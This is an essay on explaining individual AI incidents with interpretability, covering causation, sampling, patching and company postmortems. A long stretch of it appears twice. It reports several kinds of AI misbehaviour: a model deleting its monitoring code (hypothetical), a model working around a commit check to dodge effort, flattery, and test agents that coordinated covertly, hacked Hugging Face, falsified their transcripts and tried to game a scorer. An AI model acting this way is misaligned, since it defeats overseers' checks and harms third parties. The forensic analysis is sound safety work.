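# Explaining past AI incidents as a test of interpretability

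## What it means to explain a single AI incident

An AI incident is a specific, dated episode in which an AI model did something harmful or alarming outside a purely artificial setting. Explaining the incident means working out why the model did it. Aviation and healthcare have formal systems for investigating accidents, but the practice is new in AI. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) noted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing incident databases usually lack material an investigator would want, such as the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

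An AI model does offer investigators something that a pilot or a surgeon cannot. Anyone who holds a copy of the model can run it again and read every number it computes. Mechanistic interpretability is the research that explains a model's behaviour by those internal computations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a level of access and control that nobody has over a biological mind. So after a notorious episode, researchers ought to be able to look inside the model and find out why it acted as it did. Can they? (Whether the field should stand or fall by that test is a separate argument.)

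A successful incident-level explanation would show why a particular model, in a particular context, behaved as it did rather than in an acceptable way.

### Four places where a cause may lie

Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's support chatbot for the third time where her sofa is, and the chatbot replies that anyone able to read would have found the tracking page by now. The shop wanted the chatbot to apologize and give her a delivery date.

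Its engineers would probably start with the context, which is all the text the model had when it answered. That includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that the shop adds to every conversation), the customer's messages, any documents the chatbot looked up and whatever its tools returned. The system prompt may have asked for a "cheeky" tone, or the order-lookup tool may have failed, so the model had no delivery date to give. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar support agent, which gives generic advice when a usage limit stops it from getting the customer's order history.

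A cause may also lie in the model's internal computation. Before replying to the customer, the model may have represented the exchange as a quarrel between strangers on a forum, where the next line is often an insult, or as banter, where rudeness is friendly. The transcript, the full record of the run, could look the same in either case.

The model's computation is a result of its training. For example, the shop may have trained it further on old chat logs in which one employee was sarcastic to everyone.

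The cause may also lie in the serving software, the code that runs the model and carries text in and out. It may have loaded the wrong version of the model, or inserted an angry exchange from another customer's conversation into this one. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) criticises earlier work for neglecting this area. The first overview of the field focused on the model and included little on the serving systems, document stores and logs of agents' actions that dominate incidents today.

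All four can contribute to the same insult. Training made the model capable of contempt, the prompt made it more likely, the computation produced it and the software delivered it. Ezell and colleagues use slightly different categories: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They count the system prompt as part of the system because it stays the same from one use to the next. Here it counts as context because the model receives it as text like any other. They accept that the boundaries are not sharp and care more about whether a category points to a remedy, which seems right. The shop can rewrite a prompt the same day, whereas the developer would have to fix a fault in the original training.

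### How the model arrives at a reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which update them based on the surrounding text. What the layers do depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same in every conversation the chatbot has with customers. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text, so they differ from one conversation to the next.

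Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the last step. The model converts its final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token w = exp(score of w) ÷ sum of exp(score of v) over all tokens v

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

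Suppose that at the start of the sofa reply the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.90, "Your" 0.08 and "Anyone" 0.02. On average, the customer would see a civil opening in 49 tries out of 50. In the remaining try, the reply would start with "Anyone". The model would then have to continue from that word, which makes "able to read" far more likely, so one unlucky draw can lead to a whole rude sentence.

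### Tools for looking inside

Sharkey and colleagues recount that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept a person can name, such as rudeness or a late delivery. If a rudeness feature is active just before the insult, the information was present, but the model may not have used it.

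A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It gives an investigator a shortlist of what the model was representing at a given word, including things she would not have thought to look for. Somebody has to name each feature based on the texts that activate it, and the name may be wrong, so the investigator can only treat the list as hypotheses.

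Activation patching tests such a hypothesis. The investigator runs the model on two texts, for example the conversation that ended in the insult and a version that ends politely, and copies activations from one run into the other at a chosen layer and word. If the insult turns into an apology, the copied activations carried the difference. Activations that match only partly may not reproduce the behaviour, though. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a related experiment on two small open models that judged ethical dilemmas. The researchers edited activations halfway through each model to imitate a prompt with an added hint that the person telling the story was in the wrong. Edits that reproduced the activations well did not necessarily reproduce the behaviour. Edits trained to match the model's output probabilities did better.

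In steering, researchers add a feature to the activations, or remove it, and see whether the behaviour changes. This can establish that changing the activations changes what the model does, but the intervention may change other things as well. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, tested several common ways of intervening on a model, including steering, and found considerable side effects. For example, interventions aimed at gender also changed completions unrelated to gender.

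### One event and a class of events

Philosophers distinguish token causation, which holds between particular events, from type causation, which holds between kinds of event. ("Token" here does not mean a chunk of text.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives "The drought caused the famine" as an example of token causation and "Drowsy driving causes crashes" as an example of type causation.

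A causal claim about a single event can be true even when the corresponding general claim is false. Suppose a man reaches for his cigarettes, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. His reaching caused the stain, although reaching for cigarettes does not generally cause carpet stains. A general claim can also be true without any actual instances. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever died that way.

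An investigator can therefore have strong evidence that cheeky prompts cause insults and still be wrong about the sofa case, where the cause was a stranger's quarrel that the software had pasted in. The natural check is to remove the suspected cause and see whether the effect disappears, but this can fail too. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a terminally ill patient dies of an accidental overdose of morphine. The disease would have killed her without the overdose, yet the overdose was the cause of death. The same encyclopedia's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that decades of discussion of such puzzles have cast doubt on any simple account of single causes in terms of what would have happened without them. Language models have backup causes as well. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson found that some influences on a model's behaviour became visible only after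 they had removed stronger ones.

The distinction matters for interpretability because the field developed mostly around general questions. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers in an earlier line of work asked "Why did my model make this particular decision?", whereas mechanistic interpretability took shape around the question "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" Their definition of understanding is also general: the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

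Explaining a single case may well require general findings of this kind. Hume, Mill and others thought that one event causes another only because the pair is an instance of a wider regularity, and on that view the general work comes first. But if a feature promotes insults across thousands of prompts, the investigator still has to show that it was active in the sofa conversation and that this reply depended on it.

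### Why this rather than that

The answer to "Why did the chatbot insult her?" depends on what the person asking thinks it could have done instead. Miller's survey of research on how people explain things to each other, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), found that they usually want to know why an event happened instead of another event they had in mind, which Miller calls the foil. If the foil is an apology, the chatbot's engineers should look for whatever turned the reply hostile. If the foil is silence, the answer may be only that the software makes the chatbot answer every message. If the foil is an insult about her taste in sofas instead of her reading, the mention of a tracking page may be the full explanation.

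The philosopher Peter Lipton gave a rule for answering such questions, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adopts. Under this rule, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q did not happen. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that one can answer the contrastive question completely without knowing all the causes of the event, which makes the task easier for a model with billions of weights.

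Some philosophers contrast the cause, as well as the effect, with an alternative, so that a full causal claim reads "c rather than c* caused e rather than e*". The choice of c* matters when an investigator edits a prompt. Deleting the word "cheeky" and replacing it with "courteous" are different experiments, and only the first isolates what "cheeky" added to a prompt that didn't otherwise mention tone.

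The choice of contrast also determines which causes count as background. We usually say a match lit because someone struck it and don't mention the oxygen, though scientists from a planet without oxygen might. The insults in the model's training text play the same role as the oxygen. Without them, the chatbot presumably would not have produced the insult, but the same training text also preceded every polite reply it gave, so the insults in that text cannot explain the difference.

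For the more alarming incidents, the contrast people usually care about is between a mistake and misalignment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", calls an action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and a mistake if it caused harm without realising. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. The deletion looks the same whether the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make the system faster, or meant to escape oversight. A simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough if the model was confused, but a model that meant to escape oversight will find a way round it.

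### Explaining something that happened by chance

Even with the right contrast, the reply depends on a random draw as well as on the model's computation. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that a statistical explanation must show that the event was highly probable. By that standard, nobody could explain the sofa insult, because it began with a draw that had a probability of 0.02.

Railton's *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978) rejected the requirement. A truly random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black produces both results by the same mechanism, so it would be odd if we could explain why it stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. For Railton, explaining a chance event means describing the mechanism behind it and the chance, however small, that the mechanism gave it. In the chatbot case, the investigator therefore has to explain why "Anyone"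 had a probability of 0.02 when it should have had something like one in a million, but not why the bad draw fell on that Tuesday.

Railton required the process to be genuinely indeterministic, as radioactive decay seems to be. A computer's random draw usually is not, because software generates it from a starting value. An engineer who had recorded that value and everything else about the run could in principle repeat the draw. We can therefore ask the more ambitious question of what the chatbot would have said to this customer if the prompt had been different and the random draw the same.

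Ravfogel and colleagues made that question precise. They add a random number to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but all the randomness is in the added numbers and the rest of the computation is fixed. When an investigator changes the prompt and reruns the model, new random numbers are drawn, so she gets a new, unrelated reply. To learn about the original reply, she has to reuse its random numbers or, if nobody recorded them, infer values that would have produced it.

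*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a model assigns token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and samples A. If a change raises A's probability to 0.7, sampling again with the same randomness is certain to give A.

The same reasoning gives a probability for the sofa case. Suppose for simplicity that the first token is either rude, with probability 0.02, or civil, and that removing "cheeky" lowers the probability of a rude token to 0.005. Then a quarter (0.005 ÷ 0.02) of the random draws that gave a rude opening before would still give one. The investigator can therefore say there is a 75% chance that this customer would have got a civil opening without "cheeky". I doubt that anyone can be much more definite about a single sampled event unless they have the recorded draw.

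## What it means to explain a single AI incident

An AI incident is a specific, dated episode in which an AI model did something harmful or alarming outside a purely artificial setting. Someone then has to work out why the model did it. Aviation and healthcare have formal systems for reporting and investigating accidents, but the practice is new in AI. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) noted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing incident databases usually lack material an investigator would want, such as the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts).

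An AI model does offer investigators something that a pilot or a surgeon cannot. Anyone who holds a copy of the model can run it again and read every number it computes. Mechanistic interpretability is the research that explains a model's behaviour by those internal computations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a level of access and control that nobody has over a biological mind. So after a notorious episode, researchers ought to be able to look inside the model and find out why it acted as it did. Can they? (Whether the field should stand or fall by that test is a separate argument.)

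An incident-level explanation is an account of why one model produced a particular behaviour in a particular context, rather than an acceptable alternative.

### Four places where a cause may lie

In a hypothetical incident, a customer asks a furniture shop's support chatbot for the third time where her sofa is, and the chatbot replies that anyone able to read would have found the tracking page by now. The shop wanted the chatbot to apologize and give a delivery date.

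Its engineers would probably start with the context, which is all the text the model had when it answered. That includes the system prompt (instructions the shop adds to every conversation), the customer's messages, any documents the chatbot looked up and any tool results. The system prompt may have asked for a "cheeky" tone, or the order-lookup tool may have failed, leaving the model with no delivery date to give. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar support agent, which gives generic advice when a usage limit prevents it from accessing the customer's order history.

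A cause may also be in the model's internal computation. Before replying to the customer, the model may have represented the exchange as a quarrel between strangers on a forum, where an insult often comes next, or as banter, where rudeness is friendly. The transcript, the full record of the run, could look the same either way.

The model's computation results from its training. The shop may have fine-tuned the model on old chat logs in which one employee was sarcastic to everyone.

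The cause may also lie in the serving software, the code that runs the model and carries text in and out. It may have loaded the wrong version of the model, or inserted text from another customer's quarrel into this conversation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) criticises the first attempt to map the field for focusing on the model and including little on the serving systems, document stores and logs of agents' actions that dominate incidents today.

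All four can contribute to the same insult. Ezell and colleagues use slightly different categories: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They count the system prompt as part of the system because it stays the same from one use to the next, but here it counts as context because the model receives it as text like any other. They accept that such lines blur, and they care more about whether a category points to a remedy. That seems right, because the shop can quickly rewrite a prompt, while the developer has to fix a fault in the original training.

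### How the model arrives at a reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which update them based on the surrounding text. What the layers do depends on the weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same across all of the chatbot's conversations with customers. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text, so they differ from one conversation to the next.

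Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the last step. The model converts its final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token w = exp(score of w) ÷ sum of exp(score of v) over all tokens v

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

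Suppose that at the start of the sofa reply the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.90, "Your" 0.08 and "Anyone" 0.02. The customer would see a civil opening 49 times out of 50. If the model draws "Anyone" instead, that word becomes part of the text it has to continue and makes "able to read" far more likely, so one unlucky draw can lead to a whole rude sentence.

### Tools for looking inside

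Sharkey and colleagues describe how single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept a person can name, such as rudeness or a late delivery. A rudeness feature that is active just before the insult shows that the information was present, but not that the model used it.

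A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It gives an investigator a shortlist of what the model was representing at a given word, including things she would not have thought to look for. A person has to name each feature from the texts that activate it, and the name may be wrong, so the list is a source of hypotheses.

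Activation patching can test such a hypothesis. The investigator runs the model on two texts, such as the conversation that ended in the insult and a version that ends politely, and copies activations from one run into the other at a chosen layer and word. If the insult turns into an apology, the copied activations carried the difference. Closely imitating the activations may not be enough, though. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a related experiment on two small open models that judged ethical dilemmas. The researchers edited activations halfway through each model to imitate the effect of adding a hint to the prompt that the person telling the story was in the wrong. Edits that aimed to reproduce the activations did not necessarily reproduce the behaviour, and edits that aimed to match the model's output probabilities did better.

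In steering, researchers add a feature to a model's activations, or remove it, and see whether the behaviour changes. This can show that altering the state alters what the model does, but steering may alter other things as well. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, tested several common interventions, including steering, and found considerable side effects. For example, interventions on gender also changed completions unrelated to gender.

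### One event and a class of events

Philosophers distinguish token causation, which holds between particular events, from type causation, which holds between kinds of events. ("Token" here does not mean a chunk of text.) *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) illustrates token causation with "The drought caused the famine" and type causation with "Drowsy driving causes crashes".

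One event can cause another even if events of that kind do not generally have that effect. If a man reaches for his cigarettes, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet, his reaching caused the stain, although reaching for cigarettes does not cause carpet stains in general. A general causal claim can also be true without any actual instances. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever died that way.

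An investigator can therefore have good evidence that cheeky prompts cause insults and still be wrong about the sofa incident, which was caused by a stranger's quarrel that the software had pasted in. Removing the suspected cause to see whether the effect disappears can also mislead. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a terminally ill patient dies of an accidental morphine overdose. The disease would have killed her without the overdose, but the overdose was still the cause of death. The same encyclopedia's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that decades of discussion have cast doubt on any simple account of single causes in terms of what would otherwise have happened. Language models have similar hidden causes. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, found that some influences on a model's behaviour became visible only after they had removed stronger ones.

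The distinction matters for interpretability because the field developed mostly around general questions. According to Sharkey and colleagues, earlier work addressed the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?", while mechanistic interpretability developed around the question "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" They define understanding in similarly general terms, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

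Explaining a single case may well require general findings of this kind. Hume, Mill and others thought that one event causes another only because some wider regularity covers the pair, and on that view the general work comes first. But even if a feature promotes insults across thousands of prompts, the investigator still has to show that it was active in the sofa conversation and that this reply depended on it.

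### Why this rather than that

The question "Why did the chatbot insult her?" can have different answers depending on which alternative the asker has in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller's survey of research on how people explain things to each other, found that people ask why an event happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil. If the foil is an apology, the chatbot's engineers should look for whatever turned the reply hostile. If the foil is silence, the answer may be only that the software makes the chatbot answer every message. If the foil is an insult about her taste in sofas instead of her reading, the existence of a tracking page may be the full explanation.

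*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) sets out the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule for answering such questions. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q not happening. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that one can answer a contrastive question completely without knowing all the causes of the event. This makes the task more manageable, especially for a model with billions of weights.

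Some philosophers also contrast the cause with an alternative, so that a full causal claim has the form "c rather than c* caused e rather than e*". An investigator who edits a prompt has to choose c*. Deleting the word "cheeky" and replacing it with "courteous" are different experiments, and only the deletion isolates what "cheeky" added to a prompt that didn't otherwise specify a tone.

The choice of contrast also helps determine which causes count as background. We usually say a match lit because somebody struck it and don't mention the oxygen, but scientists from a planet without oxygen might cite the oxygen instead. The insults in the model's training text are background in the same way. Without them the chatbot presumably would not have produced an insult, but they were also in the training text behind every polite reply it gave, so they cannot explain why it gave an insult rather than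 a polite reply.

For the more alarming incidents, people usually want to know whether the model made a mistake or was misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew that it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and a mistake if it caused harm without realising. The essay imagines a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it, which looks the same in both cases. If the model was confused, and was perhaps trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough, but if it meant to subvert oversight, it will find a way round the filter.

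### Explaining something that happened by chance

Choosing the right contrast still leaves a random draw between the model's computation and its reply. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that a statistical explanation must show that the event was highly probable. By that standard, nobody could explain the sofa insult, because it began with a draw that had a probability of 0.02.

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, rejected the requirement. If a truly random wheel of fortune has 99 red stops and one black, it would be odd if the wheel's workings could explain a stop on red but not a stop on black. For Railton, explaining a chance event means describing the mechanism behind it and the probability, however small, that the mechanism gave it. By this standard, the investigator of the chatbot incident has to explain why "Anyone" had a probability of 0.02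 when it should have had something like one in a million, but not why the bad draw fell on that Tuesday.

Railton required the process to be genuinely indeterministic, as radioactive decay seems to be. A computer's random draws usually are not, because software generates them from a starting value. An engineer who had recorded that value, and everything else about the run, could in principle repeat them. So we can ask the more ambitious question of what the chatbot would have said to this customer if the prompt had been different but the random draws had been the same.

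Ravfogel and colleagues found a way to make that question precise. They add a random number to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. If the random numbers are drawn from a Gumbel distribution, this gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but all the randomness is in the added numbers and the rest of the computation is fixed. An investigator who changes the prompt and reruns the model draws new random numbers, so she gets a new, unrelated reply. To learn about the original reply, she has to reuse the original numbers or, if nobody recorded them, infer which values are consistent with that reply.

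*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a model assigns token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, then samples A. If a change raises A's probability to 0.7, sampling with the same random noise will produce A again.

The same reasoning gives a number for the sofa case. Suppose for simplicity that the first token is either rude, with probability 0.02, or civil, and that removing "cheeky" lowers the probability of rude to 0.005. Of the random values that gave a rude opening before, a quarter (0.005 ÷ 0.02) still give one. The investigator can then say that without "cheeky" this customer would have had a three-quarters chance of a civil opening. That figure assumes a particular way of drawing tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that other ways can give identical probabilities but different answers about the individual case.

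Without a record of the random draw, an account may at best show what made the behaviour likely, or more likely than it should have been. A percentage alone will not satisfy many people. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports that statistical generalisations make poor explanations unless they come with a causal explanation of the generalisation.

### Four requirements

What should an incident-level explanation have to do before anyone believes it?

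An explanation should reproduce the behaviour at a stated rate. The shop's engineers run the same model on the recorded conversation 1,000 times and report that it insults the customer in 20 of the runs. A single repeat would show only that the behaviour can happen, whereas a rate lets later experiments test whether a change makes it more or less frequent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that investigators need at least the saved messages and a snapshot of the files, and that live outside services may still prevent an exact replay. A very rare behaviour may also take more runs to reproduce than is practical.

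An explanation should predict which changes would stop the behaviour, preferably before anyone tries them, since many motives fit the same action after the fact. The same essay describes a laboratory coding task in which Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, had to commit a file, but a check blocked the commit because of a backlog of old errors. In 13% of runs, the model broke its instructions and worked around the check, and it often remarked in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. The workarounds became rarer as the researchers cut the number of errors, as expected if the model was avoiding effort. The model never recommended leaving the errors alone when the researchers put the question in the third person, though it should sometimes have done so if it had wrongly believed that this was the right thing to do. Nobody had the true answer to check against, so *Model Incrimination*,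 the paper behind the essay, takes agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence.

An explanation should identify an internal state that changes the behaviour when altered. For the sofa, that might be a feature that was active in the conversation and whose removal cuts the insults from 20 in 1,000 to nearly none, while leaving the chatbot's other answers unchanged. The last condition matters because steering a model hard enough in almost any direction will stop the insults by making it incoherent. The engineers should therefore also try steering in a random direction with the same strength.

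Finally, the explanation should beat a simpler account built without looking inside the model. Such accounts can be hard to beat. Aditya and Gerson used only black-box methods, which rely on inputs and outputs alone, and *Model Incrimination* found that reading the chain of thought and changing the model's surroundings were highly effective. If the shop can learn from the transcript and a few edited prompts that "cheeky" plus a third complaint produces insults, a feature labelled "contempt" adds little. A feature labelled "banter" would add something, because an engineer could then predict that the insults would stop once the customer wrote that she was in tears, even with "cheeky" still in the prompt. If a careful reader of the transcript had expected the quarrel to get worse at that point, and the insults did stop, the shop would have learned something from the activations that it could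 not have got from the text.

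## What investigators found from documents and transcripts

Companies usually explain a model's bad behaviour by reading complaints and logs, comparing dates and undoing recent changes, without looking inside the model. Some of these explanations would be hard to improve on by reading the model's activations.

### Failures in public chatbots

In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, told a newspaper reporter that it loved him and threatened other users. Microsoft wrote in a blog post that month that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or provoke it into a tone that Microsoft hadn't designed, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It published no test results with this explanation. A few days later Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. Long conversations may explain why the chatbot misbehaved late in a chat, but they don't explain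 why it declared its love rather than, say, repeating itself.

xAI also pointed to the context after two episodes involving Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In May 2025 Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorization, and it began to publish Grok's prompts. In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. This time xAI said that a software update had put old instructions back into the prompt for about 16 hours. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. So the serving software delivered the bad text, and the text then acted as context.

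xAI said that it had found the responsible lines through ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and testing the result. That is the right kind of experiment, but xAI didn't publish how often Grok produced such replies with and without each line. It also described the fault as independent of the underlying model. That seems too generous to the model. Another chatbot might have taken the same lines as permission for mild sarcasm, so Grok's training presumably mattered too.

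OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to its training. An update that the company finished rolling out to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a few days later. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

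OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment to support it. The obvious experiment would be to repeat the training without the thumbs-up signal and see whether the flattery goes away. OpenAI returned users to the previous version, which was more balanced, so something in the update must have been responsible. But the rollback can't show which part, because the update combined several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

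Before the rollback, OpenAI had already reduced much of the harm by editing the system prompt, but this does not mean the system prompt caused the flattery. A change in one place can suppress a behaviour that comes from another, so finding what fixes a behaviour is not a reliable way to locate its cause.

Anthropic published much better evidence about the poor answers that some Claude users received in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to three bugs in the serving software:

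- From 5 August, the software sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers.
- On 25 August, a faulty configuration began to give high probabilities to tokens that should have been very rare. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer.
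- Code that Anthropic deployed the same day triggered a hidden bug in the step that picks out the most probable tokens. Sometimes the most probable token of all dropped out of consideration.

For the third bug, the engineers wrote a reproducer, a short program that triggers the fault on demand. It gave correct results on ordinary processors, which showed that the fault was in the code for Google's specialized AI chips. They confirmed that the bug had affected one model, Haiku 3.5. They couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but removed the change there too to be safe.

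Interpretability methods might not have found the third bug, because it struck after the model had computed its scores. A researcher who read the activations would presumably have seen a model that was about to choose the right word. Rerunning the prompt might not have helped either, because Anthropic found that the bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

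This is a strong explanation of why Claude's answers got worse in August, but it doesn't automatically explain any one bad answer. Even in the worst hour, 84% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the right servers, so a customer who got a poor reply couldn't assume the routing bug caused it. To check, an engineer would have had to look up the request, and Anthropic's privacy controls limited when engineers could read users' conversations.

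A similar round of complaints followed in spring 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again attributes the problems to three separate changes, made to the product built around the model while the weights stayed the same. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change reached a different share of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms.

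In their statements about Bing, GPT-4o, Grok and the 2025 Claude bugs, the companies don't mention examining activations. Doing so would probably have added little for the Claude bugs or the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt. But for GPT-4o, it might have helped show whether the model had learned to flatter people in general or to agree with whatever they said, which OpenAI's account leaves unresolved.

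### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had turned off some safeguards for the test. OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Each agent was a separate run of a model, with its own task and tools. The tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to retrieve a secret string called the flag. Some tasks are impossible because the vulnerability doesn't let anyone reach the flag. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI reported that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

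The agents were supposed to work in isolation. On 8 July one of them, stuck on an impossible task, found that it could leave messages for others in an internal store of software packages. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

One agent posted working Hugging Face credentials to this message board on 10 July. Early the next morning the same agent got confidential data out of a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, for reasons that outside investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents might have been responsible.

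### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first visit they began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and then received about 200 more. They suspected much was missing, so they took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

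OpenAI then gave Wijk and colleagues a much fuller set of transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300, all with the raw chain of thought. When they repeated the test with 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. The extra visits changed their account a good deal. They learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

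Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than the three investigators could read. They gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 worth of free access. These AI analysts searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could.

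OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models and prompts involved, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, and any concealment or collaboration. They left out how the behaviour arose in training, which OpenAI examined itself, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The investigation relied on text throughout. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run that model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't access it either. Neither Wijk and colleagues nor OpenAI report using activations. OpenAI based its own account of the models' behaviour on the models' reasoning, outputs and training records.

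### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI instead describes the attack roughly as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test.

The investigators' best evidence is that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of the first message, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and one checked the method against a real flag. But the agents had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. Agents that had already seen their calculated flag described themselves as "poisoned".

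The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI hadn't turned on any such check, and the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags they had calculated.

A mistaken belief about the scorer could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face rather than submitting their flags, but a desire for the flags could not. A stolen solution might still have helped some agents by showing them an approved route to the flag, but many were already confident that their task had no such route.

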